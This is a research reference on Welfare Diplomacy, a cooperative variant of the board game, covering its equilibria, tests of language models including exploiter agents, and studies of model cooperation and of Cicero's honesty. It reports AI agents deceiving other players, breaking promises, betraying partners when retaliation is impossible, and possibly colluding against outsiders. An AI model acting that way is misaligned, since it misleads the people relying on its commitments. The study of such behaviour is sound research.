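Diplomacy also has third parties who suffer when others cooperate. Tewolde lists collusion against outsiders among the risks that future tests of these mechanisms should cover.

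## The rules and equilibria of Welfare Diplomacy, 2023

Cooperation in Standard Diplomacy always leaves another player worse off. In October 2023, Mukobi and colleagues changed the goal of the game so that all seven players could do well at once. They also proved that on a much smaller board, players can disarm early without any of them having a reason to rearm, provided the others would punish it. The same result for the map of Europe is a conjecture, and the hobby players they consulted doubted it.

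### Three changes to the rules

Welfare Diplomacy keeps the map, the units and the way orders work, but changes how players score and how the game ends:

- After each winter, every player receives Welfare Points equal to the supply centers it holds minus the units it has on the board.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years, even if somebody holds 18 centers.
- Each player tries to collect as many Welfare Points as it can, and there is no winner.

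Players also have more freedom in winter. A power may disband as many units as it likes, even if it has enough centers to keep them, or build as many as its centers allow, but not both in the same winter. Units can't outnumber centers, so a player's score for a year can't be negative. Players keep the points they earned even if they later lose every center.

Suppose France starts with its usual three centers and three units. In the first year it captures Spain and Portugal but builds nothing. In the second winter it disbands two units. In the third year Germany captures Paris, and France builds two new units to defend itself:

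| Year | Centers | Units after winter | Points for the year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The attack lowered France's score by three points that year, one for Paris and two for the new units. If the game ended after year 3, however, France should have disbanded its last unit instead of building, which would have given it a total of 10 points. Units are worthless in the final winter because they will never move again.

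Each year, the players' combined points equal the number of owned centers minus the number of units on the map. The most they can earn in a year is 34, when every center has an owner and no units remain. If Germany takes Paris from France, one point a year moves from France to Germany and the total stays the same.

The total is therefore an incomplete measure of cooperation. A player who conquered all of Europe and then disbanded their army would also earn 34 points a year, while the other six players earned nothing. Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' scores instead of adding them, would be zero for this outcome.

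The game also depends on players not caring about rank. Mukobi and colleagues told the language models that the aim is to maximize their own points, not to have the most. If players treated the highest score as a win, France would again have a reason to hurt Germany even when doing so earned France no points.

Organizers can choose how many years a game lasts. Mukobi and colleagues mostly used ten. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) used four for games in which agents negotiated through translation software.

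### What a test of cooperation needs

Mukobi and colleagues set three criteria for a test of cooperative capability and argue that Standard Diplomacy meets none of them.

A game for measuring cooperation should let all the players gain by working together and give each a selfish reason to take part. One way to make this precise is to require that some Nash equilibria be Pareto improvements on others. Reaching a good outcome should also take considerable skill at cooperating. Standard Diplomacy doesn't qualify because its total payoff is fixed, so the players as a group can't gain.

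Skilled play in Welfare Diplomacy should also rely more on cooperation among all the players than on betrayal or alliances against outsiders. In Standard Diplomacy, even a brief alliance harms another player, so Mukobi and colleagues expect a skilled player to put much of its effort into deceiving and undermining others. Training an agent to win Standard Diplomacy would encourage the same skills.

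The remaining criterion is that players should face a bargaining problem, in which they disagree about which good outcome to choose and risk a bad one if they can't agree. England and France can have one over Belgium, since fighting may leave both worse off. But all seven players together can't have one in Standard Diplomacy, because no outcome is worse than another for the group as a whole.

The arguments about joint gains and bargaining follow from the fixed total. The argument about skilled play is a plausible judgment about how good players spend their effort. But a good Standard Diplomacy player also has to find joint plans and earn an ally's trust, and those skills could be useful in a more cooperative game.

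### Why other scoring rules were not enough

Mukobi and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of keeping the ordinary game and scoring it differently, for example with the draw-size or sum-of-squares systems that hobby players already use. Both systems divide a fixed number of points, which was also why they rejected the standard game. In *Moderate scoring systems*, a webDiplomacy user also complains that sum-of-squares scoring encourages strong players to fight over centers they don't need for a win or a draw, and gives players with one or two centers almost no reason to fight for survival.

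"Welfare Diplomacy" gives more serious consideration to a third option, in which the game would end after a fixed number of turns and each additional center would add less to a player's score. For example, the score could be the square root of the number of centers. Two players with four centers each would then score 2 apiece. If one took a center from the other, its score would rise by 0.24 to 2.24, and the other's would fall by 0.27 to 1.73. Because the loss is larger than the gain, a war that either side is equally likely to win would lower both players' expected scores.

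This game is general-sum and might well be peaceful. Mukobi and colleagues think it could have better and worse equilibria, little betrayal and real disputes over territory, but they object that peace would be too easy. Players would give up nothing by keeping units, so they could take the unclaimed centers and then leave their units in place as a defense for the rest of the game.

In Welfare Diplomacy, each unit a player keeps means one fewer point for that player every year. Players who keep their armies and don't attack are safe but give up points. To earn those points, they have to agree on a way to disarm that doesn't tempt anyone to attack. The authors suspect that this takes much more cooperative skill, though they didn't test Welfare Diplomacy against standard Diplomacy.

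### A board small enough to analyze

Mukobi and colleagues analyzed a toy version of the game to show that such an agreement can hold. Each player has one home center with a unit in it. Each home borders only one province, which has an unclaimed center. These middle provinces all border one another, so an attacker has to pass through the one next to a player's home before reaching it.

The players follow this plan:

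1. In the first year, each player moves its unit into the province in front of its home and claims the center there.
2. Nobody gives any more orders until year $k$.
3. In the winter of year $k$, everyone disbands.
4. If a player departs from the plan, the others take enough of its centers that it gains nothing.

After the first year each player has two centers and one unit, so it earns one point a year. Once it disbands, it earns two. In a game of $T$ years, its total is

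$$(k-1) + 2(T-k+1) = 2T-k+1$$

If $T$ is 10, players who disarm in year 1 earn 20 points each, and players who wait until year 10 earn 11. Each player loses a point for every year they wait.

This formula comes from the paper's appendix. In the main text, Mukobi and colleagues write that players who all wait until the end to disarm can earn points only in the last round. The appendix is right, because players with two centers and one unit would also earn a point in each earlier year. This discrepancy doesn't change the result of comparing waiting with disarming early.

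By Theorem 1, the plan is a Nash equilibrium for every $k$ except $T-2$ on boards with at least six players. The game therefore has a series of equilibria, and every player prefers those with earlier disarmament. Players can still get stuck in a worse equilibrium because none of them can gain by changing strategy alone.

### Why early disarmament is harder to protect

Suppose first that everyone plans to wait until the last winter to disband. Attacking fails, since a lone unit can't enter an occupied province without support. The only temptation is to disband early for an extra point. But the other players still have their units, and two of them can move into the early disarmer's two empty centers the next year. One then stays there to prevent that player from building again. This punishment works with as few as three players and takes little planning.

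The arrangement is also rather perverse, because the player that disarmed gets punished. An agent that always disarms, like the one described at the start of this reference, would lose everything here.

Suppose all players agree to disarm in year 1. A player who secretly intends to break the agreement can keep its unit that winter and build a second one at home. The next year it can capture two more centers while nobody else has a unit to stop it. To punish it, the others have to rebuild and then coordinate their moves.

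The proof covers the positions that can result. The victims typically rebuild wherever they can, move into the middle provinces in spring, and take back centers in fall. Sometimes two of them deliberately order their units into the same empty province. Both moves fail, but the aggressor's unit can't retreat there, so it must disband or withdraw to a home province. A home has only one exit, so one unit in front of it can trap the aggressor.

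The players thus earn more by disarming early, but they must cooperate better to protect the agreement. Mukobi and colleagues suggest comparing groups of agents by which of these equilibria they reach. This would be a better measure than peacefulness alone as long as the agents can also carry out the punishment, since a group that disarms in year 1 but never rearms when attacked gets the high score without reaching that equilibrium.

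### The one year that fails

Disarming in year $T-2$ fails because a betrayal then has just enough time to pay off. In a ten-year game, this is year 8. Here is how a player can profit by keeping its unit that winter and building another:

| Year | Points if it keeps the agreement | Its centers and units if it breaks the agreement | Points if it breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 centers, 2 units | 0 |
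| 9 | 2 | 4 centers, 1 unit | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 centers, no units | 4 |
| Total | 6 | | 7 |

The others start to rebuild after year 9, but they can't always take back enough centers in year 10. If everyone had agreed to disarm in year 7 instead, the others would have another year after the same betrayal, in which they could take all the betrayer's centers. The betrayer would then earn 0, 3, 4 and 0 points, a total of 7, compared with 8 if it had kept its word.

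If the agreed year were 9, the betrayer could earn nothing that winter and four points in the final winter, the same total it would have earned by keeping the agreement. In year 10, no time remains for an attack.

Players who disarmed in year 1 don't have the same opportunity in year 8, because they no longer have any units. A disarmed player has only one home center to build in, so it can rebuild only one unit at first, while a player who never disarmed can start with two, one of them already in the middle of the board. The rebuilt unit can't reach another player's home within a year, and its owner breaks even at best. On this board it is therefore safest to complete disarmament well before the end.

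Any game with a known last year has some point after which punishment comes too late. That point depends on the board and on how far units can travel, so there is no reason to expect it to be year 8 on the full map.

### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

A Nash equilibrium can include threats that players wouldn't want to carry out. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, following the plan remains in every player's interest whatever has happened so far. Mukobi and colleagues note that their equilibria may not be subgame-perfect, because a player might earn more by not helping to punish.

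If one player attacks, the other five have to decide whether to rebuild. Each new unit means its owner earns one fewer point a year. If four players can contain the aggressor without the fifth, the fifth does better to stay disarmed and leave the rebuilding to them. DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents created a similar temptation for bystanders. In Welfare Diplomacy, a punisher can make up some of the lost points by keeping a center it captures, but there may not be enough captured centers for every punisher.

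The players could punish a betrayer by taking its centers for the rest of the game, or they could eventually forgive it and return to the earlier arrangement. Mukobi and colleagues point out that forgiveness leads to higher Nash welfare but requires the players to rebuild trust.

The theorem considers only one betrayer at a time, which is a more serious gap for Diplomacy. A Nash equilibrium can be vulnerable to two players who break an agreement together, and most successful attacks in Diplomacy involve at least two players. Two betrayers would start with four units instead of two, and only four of the six players would be left to resist them. The paper acknowledges this limitation of Nash equilibria in general, and also notes that the concept unrealistically assumes all players know each other's plans, whereas real players would have to negotiate them.

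### Two players and one province

Theorem 2 concerns a dispute over territory. Mukobi and colleagues added another player's home next to one of the middle provinces, so two players now border the same unclaimed center, which only one of them can have. As before, everyone then disbands in the first winter.

The player who gets the shared province has two centers and earns 20 points in ten years. The other has only its home and earns 10. The theorem establishes that both ways of assigning the province are Pareto-efficient Nash equilibria, and each of the two players naturally prefers the one in which it gets the province. (The proof excludes three-year games, where disarming in the first year means disarming in year $T-2$.)

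If neither gives way, both may keep ordering their units into the province and bouncing for the whole game. Each would then have one center and one unit, and earn nothing until it disbanded the unit in the last winter. Each would get one point over ten years, compared with 10 for a player that gives up its claim.

Nothing in the game determines which player should give way, since the group's total is the same in either case. The players could take turns holding the province. Suppose the one without it rebuilds its unit in the winter of year 5, occupies the province in year 6, and disbands again. The two players would then earn 14 and 15 points, only one fewer in total than if one had kept the province throughout. But everyone else would have to believe that the new unit was for the handover, not an attack.

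Trading Welfare Points would be simpler and safer. The player with the province could give five points to the other, leaving each with 15. Welfare Diplomacy considers allowing such trades but leaves them out. Players therefore have to settle using centers, units and promises, which makes the bargaining harder and probably a better test of their skill.

Similar disputes seem likely on the real map. In the paper's example, Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy could all want some of the Balkan centers in Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece. Even an amicable division of Europe would leave some players with fewer centers than others, because 34 centers don't divide equally among seven players.

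### From the toy board to Europe

Both theorems apply only to toy boards. Mukobi and colleagues conjecture that the full game also has equilibria in which the players occupy the unclaimed centers and then disarm on a schedule that never makes betrayal worthwhile. They also conjecture that the full game has bargaining problems, which seems fairly safe to assume because there are many ways to divide the centers. The conjecture about equilibria is harder to judge.

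Disarmament is unusually easy to arrange on the toy board because the players are in identical positions, each has one unit to give up, and each can be attacked at home from only one direction. On the full map, powers start with three or four units and have different numbers of neighbors. If Austria and Turkey each disband one unit a year, Austria may become vulnerable long before Turkey does. Any agreement would need to account for such differences, and a coalition could potentially undermine the agreement even if no single power could.

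There are also many more ways to break an agreement than in the toy game, where players know exactly which orders count as a violation. A fleet in a useful sea province can threaten several coasts at once, and its owner can claim it is there for defense.

### What hobby players expected

Welfare Diplomacy's designers also asked people with experience of Diplomacy about the variant. They posted the rules and a dozen questions on Reddit, two Diplomacy websites and several Discord servers, and offered small prizes for the most insightful answers. None of the respondents had been able to play the variant before answering.

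The respondents mostly liked the rules and expected more stable alliances than in the standard game, with agreements to disarm and not to attack. But they thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would reach an agreement early and keep it. They also doubted that disbanding every unit would be an effective strategy.

They predicted that players would open much as they do now, building armies and expanding. Cooperation and some disarmament would follow in the middle of the game. Near the end, players would disband many units to collect points, and some would still betray their allies.

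The respondents' predictions are consistent with the theorems. Theorem 1 establishes only that disarmament, early or late, would be stable if players reached it. The respondents in effect predicted an outcome close to the less profitable equilibria, where everyone stays armed for most of the game. They also expected late betrayals, which fits the failure of year $T-2$, since both depend on the victims having too little time to respond.

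The respondents may have been carrying over habits from standard Diplomacy, which rewards conquest. Players used to betraying their allies might take a while to notice that keeping armies now lowers their score. On the other hand, they know the real map in far more detail than the toy board can represent, including how hard it is to defend a country with too few units. Their answers are some evidence against the conjecture about early disarmament, but not strong evidence.

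Some respondents also raised the problem of stalemate lines, which are arrangements of units on Diplomacy's map that an attacker can't break through however many units it has. One respondent predicted that a country would reach such a line, disband the units it didn't need, and "farm welfare points" for the rest of the game. If three units can protect eight centers, their owner earns five points a year without having to trust or talk to anybody.

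This could make the end of the game dull, and part of a player's score might reflect a defensible position on the map instead of a good agreement. Respondents expected England, France, Russia and Turkey to benefit most from the new rules, and Austria and Germany to suffer. A researcher could check for an effect of position by comparing the same agents' scores with and without messages, or by counting how many of a player's centers its neighbors could have attacked.

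The authors also asked about making points worth more in some years than others, and about letting players give up points to build more units than they had centers. Responses were mixed, and the authors adopted neither rule.

### No experts to learn from

Unlike standard Diplomacy, Welfare Diplomacy has no community of skilled human players, so researchers can't train an agent on skilled human play, as they did with DipNet, or test it against experts. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage, but hope that AI systems will eventually cooperate well with very little human data.

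The lack of experts also makes the game's results harder to relate to human behavior. If an agent disbands its last unit in year 4, researchers can't look up how often strong players do the same or what usually happens to them. They have to judge the decision by testing the agent against opponents that try to exploit it.

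## Welfare Diplomacy played by language models

Mukobi and colleagues tested Welfare Diplomacy on six language models from 2023. When copies of GPT-4, the best of the six, played all seven powers, they disarmed steadily and earned high scores. But when one power turned aggressive, the GPT-4 agents playing the others did little to stop it, and one disbanded its last unit while its neighbors were losing territory.

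### How the models played

The six models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, a base version of GPT-4 that hadn't been trained as a chat assistant, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 (70B). The researchers used only prompts and didn't train any of the models on the game. The prompts explained the rules and gave each power the current position, its messages from that turn, summaries of earlier conversations and everyone's recent orders. The model answered with private reasoning, a list of orders and messages to other powers.

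Games had three rounds of messages per turn and lasted ten in-game years unless the researchers were varying the length. Most games used more than three million prompt tokens (words or parts of words), so the researchers could afford only five games per condition.

The prompt also warned that a power would need some military strength to defend itself and enforce agreements, but added that a power with strong peaceful alliances might do well to disband units. It described Welfare Points as a measure of how much a power had invested in its citizens' welfare. It told the model, "Do not romanticize things, be realistic."

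### Root Nash welfare

To score a group of players, Mukobi and colleagues divide each player's Welfare Points by the number of years, multiply the seven results together, and take the seventh root:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{7} u_i\right)^{1/7}$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s average points per year. The root converts Nash welfare, a product of seven scores, back into points per year, which are easier to interpret. If every player earns 4 points a year, the result is 4. If six players earn 4.5 and one earns 1, the ordinary average is still 4, but root Nash welfare falls to 3.63.

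For an upper limit, the researchers wrote a fixed plan that divides the map as evenly as possible. Every power takes its share of the unclaimed centers in the first year and disbands all its units that winter. Six powers end up with five centers each and Italy with four, so the score is

$$(5^6 \times 4)^{1/7} = 62{,}500^{1/7} \approx 4.84$$

If the powers took the same centers but kept their starting units for the whole game, the score would be only 1.64.

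Lending Italy a fifth center for the second half of the game would lower the product of Italy's and the lender's scores from 2,000 to 1,980. Italy would lose one point because it would need a unit for one winter to take the center. It would then finish with 44 points instead of 40, and the lender with 45 instead of 50.

### Seven copies of the same model

GPT-4 had the highest root Nash welfare in self-play. Both it and Claude 2.0 scored higher than a group of players that chose their actions at random, but many of the other agents did no better than random, and Claude Instant 1.2 came last. Random play is probably a stronger baseline than it sounds, because a player that picks winter orders at random will disband some units and earn points for it.

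Illegal orders don't seem to explain the low scores. Mukobi and colleagues also measured basic proficiency, which averages the shares of correctly formatted answers, legal orders, and owned centers. Most models did well on this. Llama 2 gave legal orders but played badly: it captured no additional centers and seemed to alternate between disbanding many units and building new ones.

GPT-4's games were calm. In the five that the researchers read closely, its agents took unclaimed centers, soon began to disband units, and never rearmed. They rarely tried to enter occupied territory and didn't form alliances against anyone.

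The models also hardly bargained. In one game, Austria announced it would move toward Serbia and Bulgaria. Turkey replied that it wanted Bulgaria too, and Austria gave it up at once. This avoided a damaging standoff, but it also meant the games showed little about how GPT-4 handles a real dispute.

The agents also missed points they could have earned. The paper reproduces a prompt from the fall of 1903, when six centers still had no owner. France had an army in Marseilles, next to Spain, and a fleet in the Mid-Atlantic, next to Portugal. It told the other powers that the army would hold and the fleet would sail to the North Atlantic. France could have taken Spain and Portugal instead and earned two more points a year for the remaining eight years, without taking anything from another power. Together, the seven powers had earned 16 of a possible 34 points in 1902.

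None of the six models acquired as many centers as the fixed plan did. Skilled cooperators would presumably have noticed the empty provinces and agreed on who should get them. GPT-4's high score therefore seems to be due more to its readiness to disarm than to good joint planning.

### The effect of messages

When Mukobi and colleagues removed messages, root Nash welfare fell significantly, but basic proficiency barely changed, so the silent agents could still play the game. Root Nash welfare tended to rise as the number of message rounds per turn increased.

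More rounds of messages also meant more reasoning. An agent reasoned again and wrote a new list of orders in every round, and the game carried out only the last list. Some of the improvement could come from this extra reasoning.

In 2026, Mohammed and colleagues compared games in which agents exchanged real messages with control games in which they were silent or exchanged random ones. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, played all seven powers in four-year games with five rounds of messages per phase. Nash welfare was higher with real messages than in either control, so the content of the messages seems to matter, not just their presence.

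Their agents did not reveal exact orders in their messages, so the benefit probably didn't come from matching orders, as it would in an attack on Burgundy. General assurances may have been enough. When three of the powers used another language and software translated messages between the two groups, welfare stayed fairly stable while failed orders and clashes between units varied more, which would also fit this explanation. The software sometimes turned "disarmament" into "armament", and games with more of these mistakes tended to have more clashes (correlation 0.34).

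### Fewer captured centers than in the standard game

Mukobi and colleagues also counted how often one player captured a center from another in each game. Language models did this much more often in Standard Diplomacy than in Welfare Diplomacy.

The messages and reasoning differed too. In the standard game, GPT-4 planned attacks with allies and sometimes misled its neighbors. Austria told Russia that it was leaving Galicia as a demilitarized zone while moving one army from there into Ukraine and another into Galicia. Germany told France that it would take Brest, a French home center, as "a defensive move".

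This is evidence that the new rules reduce conflict, but the researchers changed the prompt along with the rules. They did not mention citizens' welfare to agents in the standard game or suggest to them that peaceful powers might disarm. The comparison would be fairer if both scoring rules were explained in equally neutral language.

The researchers tested changes to the Welfare Diplomacy prompt, including one that renamed the points "Oppression Points". But they ran the full set only on Claude Instant 1.2, which played worse than random under every version. In a smaller set of tests on Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, the changes left welfare unchanged or lowered it. The prompt's wording may therefore account for some of GPT-4's peacefulness, but it isn't clear how much.

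GPT-4 fought far less than people usually do, even in standard Diplomacy. Welfare Diplomacy may have less effect on a model that already rarely attacks than on one that plays to win.

### A player that waits and then attacks

To find out whether the peaceful agents could protect themselves, Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that combines GPT-4 with FPPI-2, the no-press agent from DeepMind:

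1. It plays as an ordinary GPT-4 agent until the other players have ten or fewer units left, or until three years have passed.
2. It then lets FPPI-2 choose its orders and captures as many centers as it can.
3. Once it has more than ten centers, or when two years remain, it switches back to GPT-4, disbands its units and collects points.

The researchers first tried prompting language models to exploit the other players, but this worked much less well than their later method. GPT-4 may therefore be peaceful in self-play partly because it lacks skill at conquest.

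The exploiter's attack began by the fourth year of ten, which usually left the victims plenty of time to respond. On the toy board from the previous section, betrayal benefited the betrayer only when it came too late for the others to retaliate.

### Measuring exploitability

The exploitability score is the number of points per year that players gain by becoming exploiters. Mukobi and colleagues calculate it in three steps. For each exploiter, they subtract the power's average score in self-play from its score as an exploiter. If several players exploit together, they keep only the smallest gain in the group. They then take the best result among the groups they tested:

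$$E = \max_{C}\; \min_{i \in C}\; \big(u_i^{\text{exploit}} - u_i^{\text{self-play}}\big)$$

Here $C$ is a group of exploiters and $i$ is one of its members. The smallest gain matters because a player has no selfish reason to join a group that leaves it worse off. A positive score means that at least one group could make all its members better off by attacking.

The researchers tested five powers as single exploiters and five pairs of exploiters. They paired powers that were not neighbors, such as France and Russia, because they didn't expect the exploiters to coordinate their attacks.

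Two exploiters can conquer more of the map than one and still get a lower score. Suppose every power earns 4 points a year in self-play:

| Exploiters | Points per year | Gains | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| England | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| France and Russia | 6.5 and 5.0 | 2.5 and 1.0 | 1.0 |
| England and Turkey | 5.8 and 5.4 | 1.8 and 1.4 | 1.4 |

With these invented numbers, exploitability is 3.0 for one exploiter and 1.4 for two. France and Russia together gained 3.5 points, more than Germany did alone. But they shared the conquered centers, and the formula includes only Russia's gain. Mukobi and colleagues found the same pattern in the real games. A lower score for two exploiters therefore doesn't mean the victims defended themselves better against a pair.

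### GPT-4 under attack

A single exploiter could profit. In one game, Germany had captured an English home center by the spring of 1905 and built three new units. France, with one unit left, told Germany, "I'm glad to see our peaceful coexistence continues." That winter, Austria described Germany's aggression as worrying, then disbanded its only unit.

In another game, France and Russia were the exploiters. Germany reasoned that its alliances should provide enough support if France or Russia attacked, but it didn't ask its allies for help or block the French army from entering Munich. By the winter of 1906, Russia had taken every Turkish center, but Turkey still described its strategy of disbanding units as successful in its private reasoning.

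The GPT-4 agents often recognized that a neighbor was behaving aggressively, but they rarely changed their plans in response. They could have kept a unit in a threatened center or rebuilt during the winter, neither of which requires another player's agreement. They could also have asked another neighbor to threaten the aggressor from behind.

Seven exploiters playing one another scored lower than seven ordinary GPT-4 agents. Exploitation benefits a player only while most of the other players remain peaceful.

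### Peacefulness and skill

The fixed plan that sets the upper limit is almost the same as the always-disarming agent described at the start of this reference. GPT-4's high welfare in self-play could therefore reflect a strong inclination to disarm, skill at cooperation, or both.

An agent with the skill to defend a disarmament agreement should have high welfare and low exploitability in the exploiter test. GPT-4 had high welfare but was easy to exploit. An agent that never disbands a unit might be hard to exploit, but it would have low welfare, so a good evaluation needs both measures.

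A high exploitability score is strong evidence of weak defenses in a model that does well in self-play, such as GPT-4, but it is harder to interpret for one that does poorly. If seven copies of Llama 2 leave most of the neutral centers unclaimed, an outsider could beat Llama 2's self-play score just by collecting them. The formula would count this as exploitation even though the other players lost nothing. Reporting how much the other players lost would help distinguish the two cases.

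A low score would also be weak evidence that an agent is safe from exploitation. The test uses only one kind of exploiter, which follows a fixed schedule and doesn't plan to deceive anyone. A better exploiter might negotiate a treaty that leaves its neighbor's border open, or attack just before the game ends. In principle, the measured gain is a lower bound on what the best exploiter could get.

In practice, luck could push the estimate either way. The researchers played only one game with each group of exploiters and reported the highest result from five groups, which favors a group that got lucky. They warn that their error bars understate the uncertainty.

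These measures also don't distinguish cooperation from collusion, a problem that Mukobi and colleagues leave for future work. If France and Germany agree to withdraw their units from their border, they may then disarm or send those units against England, and the agreement looks the same in either case. A drop in Nash welfare would show the harm to England only after the attack, and wouldn't show whether France and Germany had planned it together. Researchers could look for collusion by reading the powers' messages and comparing how each power treats its partners with how it treats outsiders.

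### Are newer models still so trusting?

All six models are several generations out of date. Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of the 2023 tests, including the exploiter, on leading models from 2025 or 2026. The games by Mohammed and colleagues come closest, but they use one fairly small model and no exploiter. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes the Welfare Diplomacy environment among six strategy games for testing language models, with its own measures of planning, social reasoning and teamwork.

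Newer models have played many simpler games, though, and most are much quicker to respond to betrayal. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They described each possible result of the previous round and asked every model 50 times what it would do next. Four models always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini did so 41 times. But when told that the other player had just exploited them, all except Llama defected every time.

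Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated in different situations:

| Model | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In the last of ten rounds |
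|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 is very cooperative but seldom cooperates with a player that has just defected. Gemini 3 Pro also cooperates for most of the game, then always defects in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. This resembles the late betrayals that hobby players expected in Welfare Diplomacy. Llama 3.3 cooperates more often after a defection than after cooperation.

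The overall cooperation rates are less reliable than these responses. Claude Opus 4.6 and the other leading models played only against simple programs, with one trial per combination, while GPT-5 Nano and the smaller models also played each other. The difference in opponents could explain some of the gap between 1.5 and 71.5 percent.

Newer models aren't consistently more cooperative, either. Affonso found that cooperation rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. *The Multi-Agent Minefield*, a LessWrong post, reports how often copies of a model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. Claude 4.5 models did best, followed by Llama 3.3 and GPT-5, and greater general capability didn't always help. These results give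 only limited support to Mukobi and colleagues' suggestion that cooperative capabilities might improve as models grow, although simple games measure inclination at least as much as capability.

Small changes in wording can also have large effects. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost all the time. The Welfare Diplomacy prompt contains a very similar instruction. So does CoopEval, where newer models also mostly defected unless they had a mechanism to support cooperation. With the original prompt, today's models might be less trusting than GPT-4 and less willing to disarm in the first place.

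Newer models may also be more deceptive than GPT-4. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. Without being told to deceive, they signaled intentions they didn't plan to follow and reasoned about what their opponents believed. A nuclear crisis invites much more suspicion than a game about citizens' welfare, so some of the difference from GPT-4 may come from the setting.

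Together, these studies make it unlikely that the best current models would be as credulous as GPT-4 was in 2023, but they don't show that the models could protect a disarmament agreement. Retaliating in a prisoner's dilemma takes one word, and defecting scores higher that round anyway. In Welfare Diplomacy, a player has to notice the threat from a list of unit positions, give up points to rebuild, and persuade others to do the same. A model might notice the threat but leave the rebuilding and persuading to its neighbors.

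### The Concordia contest and unfamiliar partners

Seven copies of one model have the same habits, which could make cooperation unusually easy. Mukobi and colleagues recommend also testing agents with a range of partners. The Concordia contest, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, tested agents this way in simpler settings. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's design and results.

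The contest used five kinds of social situation, played out in text. In one, workers decide whether to strike for higher pay, which works only if enough of them join. In another, two villages threatened by raiders try to form an alliance. The 25 teams all had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B, and competed by writing code around it, for example, to give it a memory or help it calculate. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, but the organizers ranked the agents on new scenarios with unfamiliar characters.

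Each agent played in two kinds of group. In resident mode, copies of the agent formed the majority and a different kind of agent joined them. This tests whether a group can keep cooperating and resist an uncooperative newcomer. In visitor mode, the agent joined a majority of other agents and had to work out how they cooperated.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. The best agents differed from that baseline mainly in being better at persuasion. The lowest-scoring agents were particularly weak at discouraging antisocial behavior, and GPT-4 had a similar weakness in Welfare Diplomacy.

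The scores are weak evidence of what stronger models could do. Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer, and several teams reported much better results on the public scenarios than on the new ones, perhaps because they had tailored their agents too closely to the public ones.

The contest's design would carry over well to Welfare Diplomacy. Putting one exploiter among six GPT-4 agents already amounts to a resident test. A visitor test would put one GPT-4 agent among six players of another kind, such as players who disarm only after everyone has promised to punish an attacker. The visitor would have to learn this custom from the others' messages and moves and help enforce it.

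## Measuring negotiation under the ordinary rules, 2022 to 2026

Changing the rules makes cooperation easier to measure, but it also changes the game. Other researchers kept full press and the 18-center victory condition. They tried to isolate negotiation by checking messages against orders, running the same game with and without talk, or replaying one position many times. Much of this work began with doubts about how Cicero, a program from Meta, had won its games.

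### Cicero's plans and promises

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero as the first AI agent to reach human level in full press. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero combines a planner with a language model. The planner, which grew out of Meta's no-press agents, predicts the other players' orders, partly from their messages, and chooses Cicero's own. The language model then writes messages that fit those orders. For example, if Cicero is playing England and its orders include support for a French attack on Burgundy, it can tell France to expect the support.

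Meta's researchers used this link to keep Cicero's promises honest, meaning that they should match what it expected to do when it made them. A language model that only imitated human players might promise support whenever a person would, regardless of the orders it was about to give.

But the planner can still choose different orders before the turn ends. Suppose Germany now writes to England, and the planner predicts that Germany will probably attack Belgium. It may order the English army to hold instead of supporting France. Unless Cicero also tells France about the change, France attacks Burgundy alone and fails. Cicero has then broken a promise that matched its plan when it made the promise.

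*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behavior in AI systems, separates two requirements for an honest commitment: a player has to mean it and then keep it. It gives examples of Cicero failing at both, including some outright lies. But a few selected messages can't show how often Cicero failed in these ways, or whether human players do so less.

### Matching messages to orders

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) set out to count such cases. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats, and collected 27,665 messages. Games lasted about three hours, with ten minutes for each movement turn.

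Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered the orders they planned to give. For Cicero, the researchers took the planner's intended orders from its logs. They also trained a parser, a program that turns sentences into a structured form, to find the orders each message mentioned. To build it, annotators labeled 8,878 passages from human games. About half of these contained no plan for a move.

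The researchers could then compare three things: a player's plans before the talks, the messages, and the final orders. Let $I_j$ be the orders player $j$ planned at first, $F_j$ the orders $j$ finally gave, and $a$ an order mentioned in a message:

- Player $i$ breaks a commitment if $i$ says it will do $a$, but $a \notin F_i$.
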